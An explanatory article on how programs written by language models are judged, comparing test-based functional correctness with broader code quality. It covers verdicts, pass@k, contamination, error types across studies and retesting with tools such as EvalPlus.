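# Functional correctness and code quality in programs written by language models

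## What tests check and what they leave out

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write computer programs from a description in plain English. Researchers usually grade these programs by running them on a set of inputs and counting a program as correct if every output matches the known right answer. *Functional correctness* strictly means that a program gives the required output for every valid input, but in practice it means that the program passes the available tests. *Code quality* is a wider term that also covers how fast and secure a program is and how easily people can read and change it.

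A program can be correct and still have a fault. Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Refining ChatGPT-Generated Code*, collected ChatGPT's solutions to 2,033 tasks from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Among them is a ten-line Python function that the study offers as an example of correct code of poor quality. Slightly condensed, and with comments added, it looks like this:

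```python
def getMinDistance(self, nums, target, start):
    min_diff = float('inf')   # smallest distance so far
    min_index = -1            # position of the nearest match
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        if nums[i] == target and abs(i - start) < min_diff:
            min_diff = abs(i - start)
            min_index = i     # stored here, never used
    return min_diff
```

The function steps through the list `nums`, compares each value with `target`, and keeps the smallest distance between a match and the position `start`. It also stores the position of the nearest match in `min_index`, which no later line uses. Deleting both `min_index` lines would not change the output for any input, so no test that compares outputs can detect them. The unused variable probably comes from the wording of the task, LeetCode's *Minimum Distance to the Target Element*, which is to find an index and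 then return its distance from `start`. (Liu and colleagues label the example as problem 1838, but the function's name and arguments match problem 1848, as shown in walkccc.me's *1848. Minimum Distance to the Target Element*.) The harm is small, but someone who edits the function later may have to work out whether it should have returned the index.

### How a judge grades a program

This is a typical *LeetCode-style task*, a short, self-contained problem with a fixed function signature. A program called the *judge* grades solutions on hidden tests. The page gives a description, three worked examples and a set of constraints. Under these constraints, the list holds between 1 and 1,000 numbers, each between 1 and 10,000, and `target` always occurs in it. LeetCode also supplies a template with the function's name and arguments. Liu and colleagues included the description and the template in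 their prompt and asked ChatGPT for the code. Because every solution has the same signature, the judge can call each one in the same way and compare its output with the expected output.

LeetCode and the contest site Codeforces don't publish their hidden tests (*VeriContest*, 2026), so researchers who want to grade programs on their own machines have to write new ones. Xia, Shen and colleagues did this for 2,869 LeetCode problems in *LeetCodeDataset* (2025). For each problem, they asked a language model for simple inputs and then harder ones, and ran a solution that LeetCode had accepted to get the expected outputs. This gave them more than 100 tests per problem on average. They concede that some wrong programs will still pass because the tests don't include extremely complex inputs.

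After the tests, the judge returns a *verdict*. The table gives the usual ones, each with a change to `getMinDistance` that would produce it.

| Verdict | Meaning | Change that would cause it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | The program returned the required output on every test, within the limits. | None |
| Wrong output | The program finished in time but returned an incorrect result on some test. | Start `min_diff` at 0, so that the function always returns 0 |
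| Compilation error | The compiler could not turn the source code into a runnable program, so no test ran. | In a Java version, declare the same variable twice |
| Runtime error | The program crashed while it was running on a test. | Let the loop run one step past the end of the list |
| Time limit exceeded | The program took longer on a test than the judge allows. | Use a `while` loop that never advances `i` |

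Tests catch a wrong program only if they include an input on which it fails. The version that always returns 0 would pass two of LeetCode's three worked examples, because the correct answer to both is 0.

A failure verdict also gives less detail than its name suggests. According to Kattis' *List of possible judgements*, a help page from a programming-contest site, the judge stops at the first error, so a program with the verdict "Wrong Answer" might also crash or run too slowly on a later test. The judge also does not check the output of a program that exceeds the time limit. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about failure labels, and it scores its own system's verdicts only on the choice between accepted and unaccepted. The verdict can also depend on how the judge runs the tests. According to LeetCode's *Frequently Asked Questions*, last modified in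 2018, the site runs all test cases in one instance of the program, so a solution that keeps data in a global variable can fail a test that it would pass if run alone.

### From verdicts to a pass rate

The simplest summary of many verdicts is *pass@1*, the share of tasks that a model solves with one attempt each. If seven out of ten programs pass all their tests, pass@1 is 0.70. A program that fails one test in a hundred counts as a failure, just like one that does not compile.

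Before 2021, researchers mostly graded a generated program by how similar its text was to a reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued against this practice in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, because many different programs do the same job. Their paper introduced OpenAI's Codex model and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. On HumanEval, programs with wrong outputs often scored higher on text similarity than programs with right ones. Tests avoid this problem because they ignore the program's text, but for the same reason they miss the flaw in `min_index`.

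A model that picks its words partly at random can write a different program each time, so one attempt per task is a noisy measure. Chen and colleagues therefore also reported *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it for a task, they drew n programs, with n at least as large as k, counted the c programs that passed, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

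where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain only failures. Averaging the result over all tasks gives the score for the benchmark.

Suppose a model writes n = 10 programs for a task and c = 3 of them pass. For k = 1, the estimate is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, C(7, 5) = 21 of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. For k = 8, the estimate is 1, because every group of eight includes at least one program that passes.

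Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed 0.30 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt passes, consistently underestimates the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. For k = 5 it gives only 0.83. This method amounts to drawing programs with replacement, so the same failure can turn up twice in a group of five. Chen and colleagues' own estimator is right on average. Any group of k independent attempts fails completely with probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected share of groups that fail completely is also (1 − p)^k.

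The best version of Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt per task (pass@1) and 77.5% with 100 attempts (pass@100). The higher figure assumes that someone already has the tests to pick out a program that works. When Chen and colleagues instead kept the program that the model gave the highest average probability per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), 44.5% of the choices passed. Pass@1 is much closer to what someone gets when they ask an assistant for one function and have no tests. Many studies now report only pass@1. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), for instance, has the model choose its most likely token at every step, which produces a single repeatable program per task.

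### Accepted programs can still crash

An accepted program had no runtime error on the tests it was given, but it may still crash on other inputs. Liu and colleagues' study shows zero compilation and runtime errors among 2,756 accepted programs. This is true by definition, since a program that crashed on a test would have counted as a failure.

How much room is left for other inputs? The constraints of the minimum-distance task allow 10^4000 different lists of the maximum length alone, and a suite of a few hundred tests covers almost none of them. Imagine a version of `getMinDistance` that reads the second element of the list before the loop starts. It crashes on every list with one element and works on all the others, so a judge whose tests contain no such list would accept it. (LeetCode includes a one-element list among its worked examples, which would expose this particular bug.)

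Deng and colleagues' benchmark uses 1,046 such cases, all submissions to the Universal Online Judge, a contest site, that passed the site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. They note that one legal input that breaks a program proves it faulty, but failing to find such an input does not prove it correct. Kattis similarly defines "Accepted" to mean that a program solved the problem "as far as we could tell".

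If the list does not contain `target`, `getMinDistance` returns infinity, which is not a useful distance. The task's constraints exclude such lists, so the function is still correct for the task, and no judge will test it on one. A programmer who copies the function into a larger application can no longer assume that the list contains `target`.

### Quality as more than correctness

The 2023 edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 25010, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), divides software product quality into nine characteristics: functional suitability, maintainability, security, safety, reliability, flexibility, compatibility, performance efficiency and interaction capability. Functional correctness is part of functional suitability, and the standard defines it as the capability to "provide accurate results when used by intended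 users". Maintainability is how effectively and efficiently the people responsible for a product can modify it, including how easily they can diagnose a fault and whether they can make a change without introducing new defects.

The standard also lists whom each characteristic affects. Functional suitability affects users and other stakeholders, such as buyers, while maintainability affects maintainers, and the two groups do not overlap in the standard's table. For example, somebody who calls `getMinDistance` gets the right number and has no reason to care about `min_index`.

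Studies of generated code cover only a few of the standard's nine characteristics. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, covers correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security, without combining them into one score. It leaves out others, such as reliability, because they are rarely measurable in single-function tasks. Researchers and practitioners also emphasize different qualities. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl et al., 2025) reviewed 109 papers on qualities other than correctness. Security was the most common subject, at about a third of papers, compared with 17% for maintainability and 13% for readability. Practitioners at the study's two industry workshops prioritized maintainability and readability.

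### What a static analyser does

Tests compare only outputs, so researchers need another way to measure maintainability. Most use a *static analyser*, a tool that checks source code against a list of rules without running it. Liu and colleagues ran Pylint and Flake8 on the Python programs and PMD and Checkstyle on the Java ones. To apply a rule about unused variables, an analyser breaks the code down into its grammatical parts and records where each variable receives a value and which lines use it. In `getMinDistance`, the comparison and the final `return` both use `min_diff`, but nothing uses `min_index`, so the analyser reports a *warning*, which is one violation of one rule, and the line where it occurs. Pylint's message for this rule, W0612, is "Unused variable 'min_index'" (*unused-variable / W0612*).

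The rule exists because such a variable is "likely a mistake", according to Astral's *unused-variable (F841)*, the documentation of another Python analyser. Programmers call this kind of pattern a *code smell*, meaning a sign, but not proof, that the code will be harder to maintain.

Some warnings have little to do with the programmer's skill. Another example from Liu and colleagues is ChatGPT's solution to LeetCode problem 1297, which asks how often the most frequent substring occurs, within limits on its length. The analyser flags the argument `maxSize` as unused. But the task's fixed signature requires that argument, and a correct solution can ignore it because a long substring never occurs more often than a shorter one inside it. ChatGPT could have avoided the warning only by adding an unnecessary line of code.

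An analyser also cannot determine whether a program solves its task. Changing the `<` in `getMinDistance` to `>` makes the function return infinity on every input and fail every test, but the warning about `min_index` stays the same and the unused-variable rule raises no new one.

### Two assistants with the same pass rate

Pass rates separate strong models less well than they used to. Kadam reports that nearly every leading model now passes nearly all the short tasks in HumanEval and similar collections. This makes it more important to know how programs from two assistants with the same pass rate may still differ.

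Two models with the same score may solve different problems. Xia and colleagues tested six models on 256 LeetCode problems released after July 1, 2024, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each solved 91 (35.55%). GPT-4o solved two more easy problems and one more medium problem, while DeepSeek-V3 solved three more hard ones. These differences are small enough to be chance, but models with equal scores can differ by more.

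One assistant's failed programs may also mostly crash while the other's return wrong numbers. A user notices a crash at once but may never notice a wrong number. Differences among the accepted programs are harder to see because they all have the same verdict. One assistant's accepted programs may break on the first unusual input, or have a `min_index` in every other function, while the other's keep working and are easy to change.

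## Running the tests and sorting the failures

A pass rate depends on four choices that an evaluator makes before running any program: which tasks to set, which judge to use, how many programs to draw for each task, and whether to include tasks whose solutions may be in the model's training data. Liu and colleagues describe each choice and report every verdict, so their study is a good example. They tested a March 2023 version of ChatGPT, which is far behind today's models, but later studies follow much the same procedure.

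### Choosing the tasks

Liu and colleagues started with the 2,617 problems on LeetCode in March 2023 and kept the 2,033 that support Java and Python and do not need a paid subscription. LeetCode grades 501 of these as easy, 1,064 as medium and 468 as hard. ChatGPT wrote one Java and one Python program for each problem, 4,066 in all. The set is large enough to break the results down by difficulty and by date, which is hardly possible with a set as small as HumanEval.

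A model's score changes with the selection of problems, even within LeetCode. *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (Zhang and Kothari, 2025) tested six models on 944 problems from four topics, including sorting and binary search. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, solved 89.3% of them in Python. It solved 84.0% of the 450 problems in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026), which were drawn at random, 150 from each difficulty grade. The larger share of hard problems in the second set does not explain the gap, because weighting the model's easy, medium and hard scores to match the first set's mix gives 83.7%. The topics and chance in the random draw probably matter more.

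The choice of problems can also change the measured gap between two assistants. On the 450 problems, OpenAI's o4-mini led DeepSeek-V3 by 17 points in Python (89.1% to 72.4%). On 200 of them that require an efficient algorithm, it led by more than 31 points (87.0% to 55.5%).

### Choosing the judge

Liu and colleagues graded the programs on LeetCode's own tests. These are hard to replace, since Zhang and Kothari counted up to 9,558 tests for a single problem. But LeetCode limits how many programs an account can submit. Over two months, Siroš, Singelée and Preneel (2024), in *GitHub Copilot*, submitted more than 50,000 programs written by GitHub's coding assistant. They opened several accounts so that they could continue when LeetCode blocked some.

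A local copy of the tests removes the limit but takes work to build. In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) made one for 99 problems from tests that Xia and colleagues had written. They dropped inputs that violated a problem's constraints and kept 9,188 tests. Some problems have several right answers, such as the same set of items in a different order, so the checker has to accept all of them. The LeetCode verdicts they report still come from LeetCode's judge. Other local judges run far fewer tests. The one in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) runs at most three public tests per program.

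Judges also differ in how they label a program that fails in more than one way. Kattis stops at the first error and reports it. The judge in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* reports the most serious failure across all tests, ranking compilation errors first, then runtime errors, timeouts and wrong outputs. A program that returns a wrong number on one test and crashes on the next would get "Wrong Answer" from Kattis and "Runtime Error" from this judge. Two studies' crash rates are therefore comparable only if their judges use the same rule.

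A program close to the time limit could pass on one submission and time out on the next, because running times vary. Rua and colleagues submitted each program to LeetCode five times, and the slowest run typically took 1.26 times as long as the fastest. In the worst case, it took 8.5 times as long.

### Counting the attempts

Liu and colleagues set ChatGPT's *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to 0 so that its answers would hardly vary. They graded the first program it wrote for each task. Most current models no longer offer this setting. Of the 13 that Rua and colleagues tested, only Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash ran at temperature 0. Rua and colleagues drew one program per problem and language, so they could not measure how much a second attempt would have differed.

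The number of tasks also limits precision. A pass rate of 66% on 2,033 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points. A pass rate of 84% on 100 tasks, a common size for sets of recent problems, has a margin of about 7 points.

Siroš and colleagues collected every suggestion that Copilot offered for a problem, often ten, and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed, which is closer to pass@10 than to pass@1. By this measure, Copilot solved 1,331 of 1,735 problems in Java (77%) and 886 of 1,284 in Python (69%). But it had fewer chances in Python, where it offered about six suggestions per problem, compared with nine or ten in Java.

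The Python figure also leaves out 469 problems for which Copilot wrote nothing after five tries. Counting them as failures lowers its Python score from 69% to 51%, while the Java score barely changes because Copilot skipped only five problems. The 69% score is the better measure of whether Copilot can solve a task when it answers, and the 51% score is the better measure of how often asking it will help.

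Missing answers still occur. In *EvoCodeBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 100 recent LeetCode problems, and 36 of DeepSeek-V3.2's 100 Python responses contained no code that their script could read. They list these separately from wrong programs. In *Beyond Pass Rate*, Arefin (2026) also treats network failures and browser errors as faults of the experiment that require a rerun.

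### Old tasks and new tasks

Liu and colleagues' collection includes LeetCode tasks from before and after September 2021, when ChatGPT's training data ended. ChatGPT solved more than half of the hard tasks from before June 2021 but about one in ten of the later ones. Its scores on easy tasks fell less. Across all difficulties, a randomly chosen accepted Python program was written for an older task than a randomly chosen failed one about three-quarters of the time.

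One explanation is *contamination*, meaning that the test tasks or their solutions were in the model's training data. People post many LeetCode solutions online, and a model trained on them may reproduce one instead of working the problem out. The other explanation is that newer problems are harder, even within LeetCode's "hard" grade. The problems' dates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

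*AlgoBench* (2026) compares original problems with altered versions as a control. GPT-4o solved 82.4% of the original problems from 2020 and 63.8% of those from 2024. The gap between its scores on the original and altered versions shrank from 38.2 points to 23.1, which implies that it solved 44.2% of the altered versions for 2020 and 40.7% for 2024. Its score therefore fell by 18.6 points on the originals but only 3.5 on the altered versions. If the score on the originals had fallen only because the newer problems were harder, the score on the altered versions should have fallen by a similar amount, so memorisation looks like the better explanation. The control is imperfect, since the changes may have made old problems harder than they made new ones.

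*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) compares programming languages. GPT-4o's pass@1 in Java was 52.0% on tasks from before the end of its training data and 32.8% on later ones. In Scala it fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which have much less public code to train on, pass@1 was low and stable. If the later tasks were simply harder, scores should have fallen in every language, although a score that is already low has little room to drop.

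A drop in accuracy after a model's training cutoff does not prove contamination. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) tests models on a related task, writing test inputs for solutions to LeetCode problems. On solutions from after October 2023, when its training data ends, OpenAI's o3-mini kept about 0.89 of its earlier accuracy. Three models with later cutoffs, whose training data could have included every problem in the set, lost about as much. The newer solutions were also harder, with an average of 289 statements to trace, compared with 220 for the older ones. Running a model with a later cutoff on the same tasks is an easy check that most studies skip.

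There is less evidence for current models. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) splits 1,000 data-science tasks from Stack Overflow by date, at June 2024. Pass rates on the 96 later tasks were about 3.5% lower on average, though some models did better on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, passed 59.3% of the earlier tasks and 63.5% of the later ones. I don't find this reassuring, because models released in 2026 have probably trained on text from well after June 2024.

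The usual remedy is to test on recent problems. Zhang and colleagues chose their 100 from a pool of 3,822 for this reason. *Evaluating and Improving LLM-based Competitive Program Generation* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) used problems from nine university programming contests held in 2024, leaving out the hardest. DeepSeek-R1 solved 5 of the remaining 80, compared with 89% of the 944 LeetCode problems. Most of that gap must come from the difficulty of contest problems, since it is far larger than any of the drops above. Because the 99 LeetCode problems in Rua and colleagues' study have public solutions, either skill or memory could explain why 12 of the 13 models passed more than 90% of their attempts.

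### ChatGPT's verdicts

The judge gave each of ChatGPT's 4,066 programs one verdict, and the counts add up:

| Verdict | Python | Java | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 1,350 | 1,406 | 2,756 |
| Wrong output | 566 | 516 | 1,082 |
| Compilation or runtime error | 90 | 87 | 177 |
| Time limit exceeded | 27 | 24 | 51 |
| All programs | 2,033 | 2,033 | 4,066 |

Of the 1,310 failures, 83% were wrong outputs, 14% were compilation or runtime errors and 4% were timeouts. Liu and colleagues also list 1,930 programs with style or maintainability problems, but these include programs with every verdict, so their count is not added to the total.

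Problem difficulty made a large difference to pass@1. The next table gives the percentages for ChatGPT and, for comparison, for o4-mini on Zhang and Kothari's 450 problems.

| Model and language | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (2023), Python | 89.0 | 67.4 | 40.0 | 66.4 |
| ChatGPT (2023), Java | 86.0 | 71.0 | 46.8 | 69.1 |
| o4-mini (2025), Python | 98.7 | 88.7 | 80.0 | 89.1 |
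| o4-mini (2025), Java | 98.7 | 89.3 | 74.0 | 87.3 |

Over two years, models closed most of the gap on medium and hard tasks, but o4-mini still failed most often on hard tasks. The rows are not strictly comparable because the tasks differ and o4-mini's later training data probably covers more of them.

ChatGPT's programs crashed or failed to compile on 1% of the easy Python tasks and 10% of the hard ones. They returned wrong outputs on 9% of the easy tasks and 49% of the hard ones. Of the Python programs under ten lines, 87% passed, compared with 27% of those over fifty lines. This does not show that length itself causes errors, because harder tasks need longer programs.

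### Looking inside the failures

Compilation and runtime errors come with a message, which makes them the easiest failures to sort. Liu and colleagues divided the 177 errors into twelve types. In Java, 45 of 87 came from an invalid index, such as reading past the end of a list. The largest group in Python was type mismatches (27 of 90), such as using a number where the code needs a list, followed by invalid indexes (25). Java had only 6 type mismatches, even though the count includes compilation errors. Liu and colleagues think the difference comes from Python's looser rules, which let a variable hold any type of value. (Their text gives totals of 97 for Java and 80 for Python, but their tables add up to 87 and 90, which also fit the pass rates.)

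A wrong output has no such message, and somebody has to trace the program to find the fault. Liu and colleagues' example is LeetCode 746, *Min Cost Climbing Stairs*. Each stair has a price, and after paying for a stair the climber may go up one or two. The climber may start on either of the first two stairs and wants to get past the last one as cheaply as possible. For prices `[10, 15, 20]` the answer is 15: start on the middle stair, pay 15 and go up two. ChatGPT wrote:

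```python
def minCostClimbingStairs(self, cost):
    n = len(cost)
    dp = [0] * (n+1)
    dp[0] = cost[0]
    dp[1] = cost[1]
    for i in range(2, n+1):
        dp[i] = min(dp[i-1], dp[i-2]) + cost[i-1]
    return min(dp[n-1], dp[n])
```

The list `dp` is meant to hold the cheapest total after paying for each stair. Here `n` is 3, and `dp` starts as 10, 15, 0, 0. When `i` is 2, the program takes the smaller of 15 and 10 and adds `cost[1]`, which is 15, so `dp[2]` becomes 25. When `i` is 3, it takes the smaller of 25 and 15 and adds `cost[2]`, which is 20, so `dp[3]` becomes 35. The function returns 25, the smaller of `dp[2]` and `dp[3]`.

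Liu and colleagues put the fault in the loop, which runs once too often, and in the final `return`. Correcting both of these, so that the loop stops at `i` = 2 and the function returns the smaller of `dp[1]` and `dp[2]`, does give 15. But the program is still wrong, because the loop adds the price of the previous stair, `cost[i-1]`, instead of `cost[i]`. On `[1, 100, 1]` the half-corrected version returns 100, and the right answer is 2. (Liu and colleagues also misexplain the expected answer. They have the climber pay for the stairs that cost 10 and 20, which would come to 30.)

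Even an error with a message can be hard to sort. In LeetCode 1093, *Statistics from a Large Sample*, the input lists how often each number occurs in a sample. The prompt as Liu and colleagues print it asks for the mean. ChatGPT's program adds up the numbers and divides by how many there are. On the example the mean is 2.375, but the program returns 2. Liu and colleagues blame integer division, which drops the fraction when the older Python 2 divides one whole number by another.

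The judge instead reported a runtime error, with 0 of 52 tests passed and the message that 2 "is not valid value for the expected return type double[]". The program should have returned a list of decimal numbers but returned a single number. Correcting the division would give 2.375, which is still a single number, so the program would still crash.

So one could classify this failure as an arithmetic error or a type mismatch. One could also attribute it to the prompt, because its description specifies one number but a comment in its template gives the return type as a list. The verdict also depends on the judge, since LeetCode checks the answer's type before comparing it, but a local judge that only compared values would have recorded a wrong output.

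Specialists also disagree about such cases. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, had two experts independently label 300 programs that crashed. Their agreement on the type of error, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Small differences between studies in the share of an error type may therefore reflect differences in how people sorted the failures.

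### Which failures have become rarer

In Zhang and Kothari's 2025 study, the closest successor to the ChatGPT study, six models each wrote one program per problem in each of five languages, and LeetCode's judge graded them. The table compares their Python results with those of ChatGPT and two newer models from *EvoCodeBench*. The figures are percentages of all programs, and the small remainders needed to reach 100% include missing answers.

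| Model | Tasks | Accepted | Wrong output | Crash | Timeout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 2,033 | 66.4 | 27.8 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 944 | 54.8 | 32.9 | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 944 | 86.6 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 944 | 89.3 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 82 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 84 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Wrong outputs are much less common than they were in 2023, although they still make up about three quarters of the failures for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Crashes have become rare for most strong models, but Gemini 3 Pro had 10 in 100 Python programs. Zhang and Kothari found no compilation errors in Python or JavaScript for any of the six models they studied. They attribute this to the simpler syntax of these languages, but it is at least partly due to how errors are classified. Nogueira and colleagues point out that a mistake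 such as an undeclared variable stops a C++ program from compiling, whereas in an interpreted language like Python it appears only when the program runs.

Timeouts have not become rarer. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, they are now the most common failure in Python. This may be partly because models make fewer logical mistakes, so more of their programs reach the largest inputs. Timeout rates vary a great deal between models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeded the time limit on 37 of the same 100 tasks.

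*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) suggests the opposite for some newer models. It covers problems with known fast algorithms and problems for which nobody knows one. Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash rarely timed out, and their failures were split between wrong answers and crashes. For two older Gemma 3 models, timeouts made up 60–70% of failed tests on the problems with known fast algorithms. These are shares of failed tests, not failed programs, so a program that fails fifty tests counts fifty times as much as one that fails a single test.

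Compilation errors remain common in less widely used languages. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's code failed to compile on one of 100 tasks in Java but on 17 in Kotlin, where it failed 22 tasks in total. In Zhang and Kothari's 2025 study, the four strongest models had compilation errors in 2–3% of their Go programs, and Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-Coder in about 7%.

Arefin's results for small models are far worse. Nine openly available models, with 3 to 27 billion parameters, wrote solutions to 2,707 free LeetCode problems in twelve languages, and LeetCode's judge graded them. Each job was one model solving one problem in one language, and 38,761 of the 325,343 jobs (12%) ended in an accepted program. Compilation errors made up 63.25% of the rest, which is more than half of all jobs.

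Some of the failures in Arefin's study may not have come from the models. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder passed an average of 22% of the tests per job there, while the 32-billion-parameter version fully solved 70–75% of Zhang and Kothari's problems. Model size and the choice of tasks probably explain some of the gap. But Arefin's script also extracted the code from each answer by looking for a block in triple quotes, and any text it left in by mistake would have caused a compilation error.

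Nogueira and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the compilation and runtime errors in 86,726 faulty programs by type. Seven models had written the programs in C++, Java, C and Rust for 1,651 contest-style problems. GPT-4.1-mini matched human labels for 81–91% of a sample, depending on the language and the kind of error. The table shows the main types as shares of each language's compilation errors (first two rows) and runtime errors (last two) when the models had no special instructions.

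| Error | C++ | C | Java | Rust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing import | 56.6% | 35.5% | 8.1% | 20.5% |
| Incompatible types | 20.3% | 21.9% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| Index out of bounds | 60.0% | 51.1% | 45.5% | 28.1% |
| Numeric overflow | 3.8% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 44.0% |

Better models can nearly eliminate missing imports, where a program uses a library function without loading the library. On the C++ tasks, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters made this mistake 1,331 times, and gpt-oss-120b, the newest model in the study, made it once. Indexing errors have been harder to eliminate. Gpt-oss-120b had fewer Java crashes than Qwen2.5 (132 against 924), but bad indexes still caused 42% of them, not much below their 52% share of ChatGPT's Java errors in 2023.

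Numeric overflow happens when a result is too large for the type of number that stores it. In debug mode, Rust checks for overflow and stops the program with an error, whereas C, C++ and Java usually carry on with an incorrect number. The same mistake is therefore a runtime error in Rust but a wrong output in Java, if a test catches it. Overflow's high share in Rust does not mean that models are worse at arithmetic in that language.

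## Retesting programs that were accepted

An accepted program has passed only the tests that the judge ran, so it may still fail on other inputs. Take a function that averages a list of numbers:

```python
def average(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total += n
    return total / len(numbers)
```

For `[2, 4, 9]` it returns 5. For an empty list, the last line divides by zero and the program crashes. The function is still correct if the task specifies a list with at least one number. But if a shop's website uses it to average each product's ratings, it causes a runtime error when someone adds a product that has no ratings yet.

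Programmers call such a promise about the input a *precondition*. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), a study of how well models write preconditions, points out that an error on an input that breaks the precondition does not count as a real one. Researchers therefore look for wrong programs among the accepted ones by generating more inputs within the task's limits and comparing the outputs with those of a reference solution. They try inputs that the task rules out separately, to find programs that would be fragile elsewhere.

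### Generating more inputs

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023; a different Liu from the one behind the ChatGPT study) introduced EvalPlus, the best-known retesting tool. EvalPlus adds tests to HumanEval's 164 tasks in two steps. In the first step, ChatGPT reads a task's reference solution and some of its existing tests, and writes about 30 new inputs. A language model is good at writing inputs that need a particular structure, such as palindromes, but it is too slow and expensive to write thousands.

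In the second step, an ordinary program makes small changes to these inputs. It raises or lowers a number by 1, and it removes, repeats or alters list items. Every valid result goes back into the pool for further changes. For `average`, the list `[2, 4, 9]` might become `[2, 4, 8]`, then `[2, 4]`, then `[2]`. EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.

The added tests exposed a mistake in ChatGPT's solution to HumanEval task 58, which asks for the distinct elements that two lists share, in sorted order. The program works like this:

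```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The last line turns the sorted list into a set, which does not keep its order, and back into a list. The bug usually doesn't show with small numbers because Python tends to return them in ascending order. In one of the original tests, the shared elements are 2, 3 and 4, which come out correctly. When EvalPlus used the list `[6, 8, 1]` for both arguments, the program returned `[8, 1, 6]`.

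Adding more inputs of the same kind eventually stops helping. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, describe the limit with a formula. Let p be the average chance that one test exposes a bug, and let ρ be the correlation between tests, meaning how strongly they tend to expose it or miss it together. Then n tests are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. That number never exceeds 1/ρ, so the chance of catching the bug levels off near

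1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

Suppose p is 0.1 and ρ is 0.05. A hundred tests are about as effective as 17 independent ones and catch the bug 83% of the time. A thousand tests catch it 87% of the time, and the rate never exceeds 88%, however many tests are run. The formula is only an approximation. In practice, the limit arises because some bugs appear on inputs that a random generator almost never draws. If it picks list lengths evenly between 1 and 1,000, it produces a one-element list about once in a thousand tries.

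Ma and colleagues gave a model people's correct and incorrect submissions to study before it wrote tests. The tests caught 90.6% of the known wrong submissions, but caught every wrong submission on only 32.6% of the problems.

### Comparing outputs with a reference solution

EvalPlus finds the right answer for each new input by running the reference solution, and it counts a program as wrong if its output differs. This works only for inputs that the task allows, because two correct programs may behave differently on others. Liu, Xia and colleagues therefore added preconditions to the code of 83 tasks, such as a check that n is greater than 0, and EvalPlus discards inputs that violate them.

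The reference solution can also be wrong. Liu, Xia and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, 10 of which had incorrect logic. One was meant to check whether a date is valid:

```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so this line rejects any day above 30 in any month, including December 31. A correct program would be marked wrong when compared with this reference solution, while one with the same mistake would pass. Liu, Xia and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions before using them.

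Without a reference solution, a model has to work out the expected outputs itself, which is far less reliable. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models wrote test suites from the task description alone. The suites caught 94–99.8% of wrong programs but accepted only 19–42% of correct ones. Most of the wrong rejections came from suites that rejected even the reference solution. Suites that accepted it rejected 5% or less of the other correct programs. Running the reference solution through a new test suite is therefore an easy and effective check.

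### How far the pass rates fell

Almost every model's pass rate fell when Liu, Xia and colleagues added the new tests, with relative drops in pass@1 of as much as 23%. The table shows results for five models, with one program per task. The last two columns are calculated from the pass rates, counting a program as correct if it passes the larger test suite and incorrect otherwise.

| Model | Pass@1, original tests | Pass@1, with added tests | Share of accepted programs that were wrong | Share of wrong programs that were accepted |
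| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 14% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 13% | 27% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 12% | 24% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 6% | 13% |
| CodeGen-16B | 32.9% | 26.8% | 19% | 8% |

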